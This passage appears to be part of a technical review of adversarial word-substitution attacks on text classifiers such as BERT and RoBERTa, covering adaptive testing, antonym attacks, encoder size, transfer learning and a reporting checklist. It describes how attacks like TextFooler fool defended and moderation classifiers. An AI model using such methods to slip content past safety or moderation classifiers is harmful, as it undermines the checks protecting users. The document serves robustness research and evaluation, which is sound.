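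Adding other defences to a high temperature didn't help much on MR. Recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8% with the high temperature alone, 24.6% with PGD added, 25.2% with FreeLB, 27.4% with ASCC and 26.9% with training on misspelled adversarial examples.

### Adaptive testing

In an adaptive test, the tester assumes the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. If the defence changes the classifier's confidence, the tester recalibrates the classifier. For a defence that votes on altered copies of a text or detects suspicious texts, the attack has to query the whole system.

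Reusing adversarial examples made for another classifier is easier but a weaker test. When Raina and colleagues tested the DDi-AT classifier on examples TextFooler had made against the vanilla classifier, it still got 52.5% right. Attacking a recalibrated copy lowered accuracy to 18.4%.

For SP-Defense, an adaptive attacker would compute a new list of powerful words for the defended classifier, since the words that flipped the vanilla one may have lost their effect. The algorithm that finds those words, EUBA, has a weakness of its own here. With two classes, the gradient of log *p* is

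gradient of log p = (1 − p) × gradient of the gap between the logits.

If *p* is 99.995%, the first factor is 0.00005, and if *p* rounds to 100%, the computed gradient can be zero. EUBA then cannot rank the words, so it may miss many flips and report too high a ρ. Recalibrating first avoids this.

Estimating ρ from random pairs of sentences and words also avoids the problem, because changing the temperature can't affect the predicted labels. Attacks that use only labels have the same advantage, although they usually need more queries.

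Even an adaptive test can miss errors, so a defence deserves more trust if several quite different attacks leave it with similar accuracy.

### Ignoring real changes of meaning

A classifier can also resist substitutions by keeping the same answer after changes that should alter it. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether defences make classifiers more likely to do this.

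The experiments used two sentence-pair tasks: MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. They included a synonym attack and an antonym attack, which replaces one word with an antonym and succeeds if the classifier's label doesn't change. For example, BERT classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. After the antonym attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of them, BERT still classified them as duplicates, with a probability of 97.6%.

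The table shows the results for BERT. Lower success rates are better for both attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy, MNLI | Synonym attack, MNLI | Antonym attack, MNLI | Synonym attack, QQP | Antonym attack, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

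SAFER, which trains on random synonyms, was by far the best defence against the synonym attack, but it made BERT more likely to overlook an antonym. The rate of overlooked antonyms rose more for RoBERTa on MNLI, from 55.9% to 67.2%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

A2T lowered the antonym attack's success against BERT on both tasks, which doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that A2T has the same drawback. Against RoBERTa, the attack's success rose by one or two points, which could be chance. The drawback therefore seems to depend on how a defence chooses replacement words. SAFER replaces words at random throughout a text without checking the result, whereas A2T keeps only replacements that pass a similarity check and fool the classifier.

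Their own method, balanced adversarial training, gives the encoder examples of both kinds. If *x* is the original text, *s* a version with synonyms and *a* a version with an antonym, it adds this term to the loss:

max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a))

Here *d* is the distance between the encoder's summaries of two texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *m* is a margin, set to 1. If the synonym version is at distance 0.05 and the antonym version at 0.30, the term is 0.75. Training lowers it by pulling the synonym version closer and pushing the antonym version away. After training, the antonym attack succeeded far less often on both tasks, but the protection against synonyms was much weaker than SAFER's.

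The researchers chose tasks and classes where an antonym usually changes the correct label, but it doesn't always, so the attack's success rates are probably too high for all the classifiers. The rise in success rate with SAFER is still informative, because the attack used the same kind of antonym on every classifier.

These studies include no comparable test of SP-Defense for sentiment or moderation. Such a test would be useful because SP-Defense may train classifiers on replacements that should have changed the label. If some of the gain in ρ on HATE comes from overlooking inserted slurs, a moderation team would prefer the classifier with the lower ρ.

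Ming and colleagues' biomedical method carries less of this risk because it hides only words its developers know are irrelevant to the label.

### Encoder size, transfer learning and generative models

Using a newer or larger encoder isn't enough on its own to protect a classifier from word substitution. Wang and Lin also attacked undefended versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a 2024 encoder with five times as many parameters as BERT-base. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler. In MRPC, the classifier decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in SciTail, whether one sentence supports another.

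| Encoder | Parameters | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 124 million | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 42.8% |
| DeBERTa-base | 184 million | 8.6% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 47.0% |
| BGE-M3 | 567 million | 6.6% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 45.0% |

Accuracy under attack depends far more on the task than on the encoder. All four encoders stay below 9% on SST-2 and above 42% on SciTail. This is likely because word substitutions easily break the connection between two sentences but seldom create one, so the attack succeeds mainly on one of SciTail's two classes.

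The weakness isn't specific to English either, as Alajmi and colleagues' attacks on Arabic classifiers showed.

Developers often start from a classifier already fine-tuned for a related task. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, tested whether this affects robustness, using datasets of hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They fine-tuned each model on 600 texts from the target dataset, either directly or after training on 12,000 texts from the other datasets. Some of the models were generative models with a classification output. The table shows each attack success rate averaged over the three target datasets and two attacks, TextFooler and A2T.

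| Model | Parameters | Direct fine-tuning | After transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 55.9% | 56.6% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 50.0% | 48.8% |

Transfer made the small encoders noticeably easier to attack. For BERT on gender bias, the attack success rate rose from 43.6% to 55.8% while accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.8%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the added vulnerability.

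Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less robustness through transfer, and the averages support this. But the three models with more than a billion parameters were not more robust before transfer, and Gemma 2B had the highest attack success rate in the table both before and after. These results give no reason to expect larger models to be safer, though the comparison isn't quite fair because those three were trained with LoRA and the others with full fine-tuning.

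Adding adversarial examples during transfer had mixed results. In one experiment, BERT trained on the three datasets in turn, and A2T then attacked it on each. With 10% adversarial examples in the training data, the attack's final success rate fell from 33.1% to 26.4% on gender bias and from 29.7% to 28.2% on political bias, but rose from 21.6% to 25.3% on hate speech.

These generative models are small and old by current standards. Wang and Lin left larger ones out of their benchmark because Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 89.5% on unaltered SST-2 texts, below BERT's 91.5%. That reason no longer holds for the strongest models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the best encoder on SST-2 in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison. These experiments don't show whether such a model also withstands substitutions better than a fine-tuned encoder.

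Some claims about differences between models rest on very little data. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports an attack success rate of 93.75% for BERT under TextFooler and 0% for RoBERTa under a different attack, BERT-Attack, and on a different task, question answering. The RoBERTa result comes from seven attacked texts. Even if the true success rate were 35%, all seven attacks would fail about 5% of the time.

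Another problem with the BERT result is that the model's clean accuracy on SST-2 was 48%, no better than guessing between the two labels. Fine-tuned BERT normally scores above 90%. On the full SST-2 test set, Wang and Lin's RoBERTa fell to 7.8% accuracy under TextFooler, so the 0% should not reassure anyone who plans to use RoBERTa.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a defended classifier should include the following:

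1. **Basic scores.** Give clean accuracy, attack success rate and accuracy under attack, with the number of texts attacked. Check that clean accuracy is normal for the dataset.
2. **A vanilla reference.** Train it on the same data for the same number of steps, and repeat both versions with several seeds.
3. **Attack settings.** State the version of each attack, its similarity limits, the text it compares against and any limit on queries or changed words.
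4. **Unfamiliar attacks.** Include at least one attack that played no part in training, and one that can change several words.
5. **Recalibration.** Report accuracy under attack before and after it, along with the temperature used.
6. **The whole system.** If the classifier uses voting or a detector, let the attack query it with these switched on. Compute a new list of powerful words for each classifier.
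7. **Robustness on new text.** Measure ρ on test sentences, and check part of it by brute force or random sampling.
8. **Changes that matter.** Test the classifier on small edits that should change the label, such as antonyms, negations or inserted slurs. Have people confirm the new labels.
9. **Valid examples.** For each classifier separately, give the share of successful adversarial examples that kept their correct label according to human readers.
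10. **Cost.** State the training time, the hardware and the number of passes needed to classify one text.
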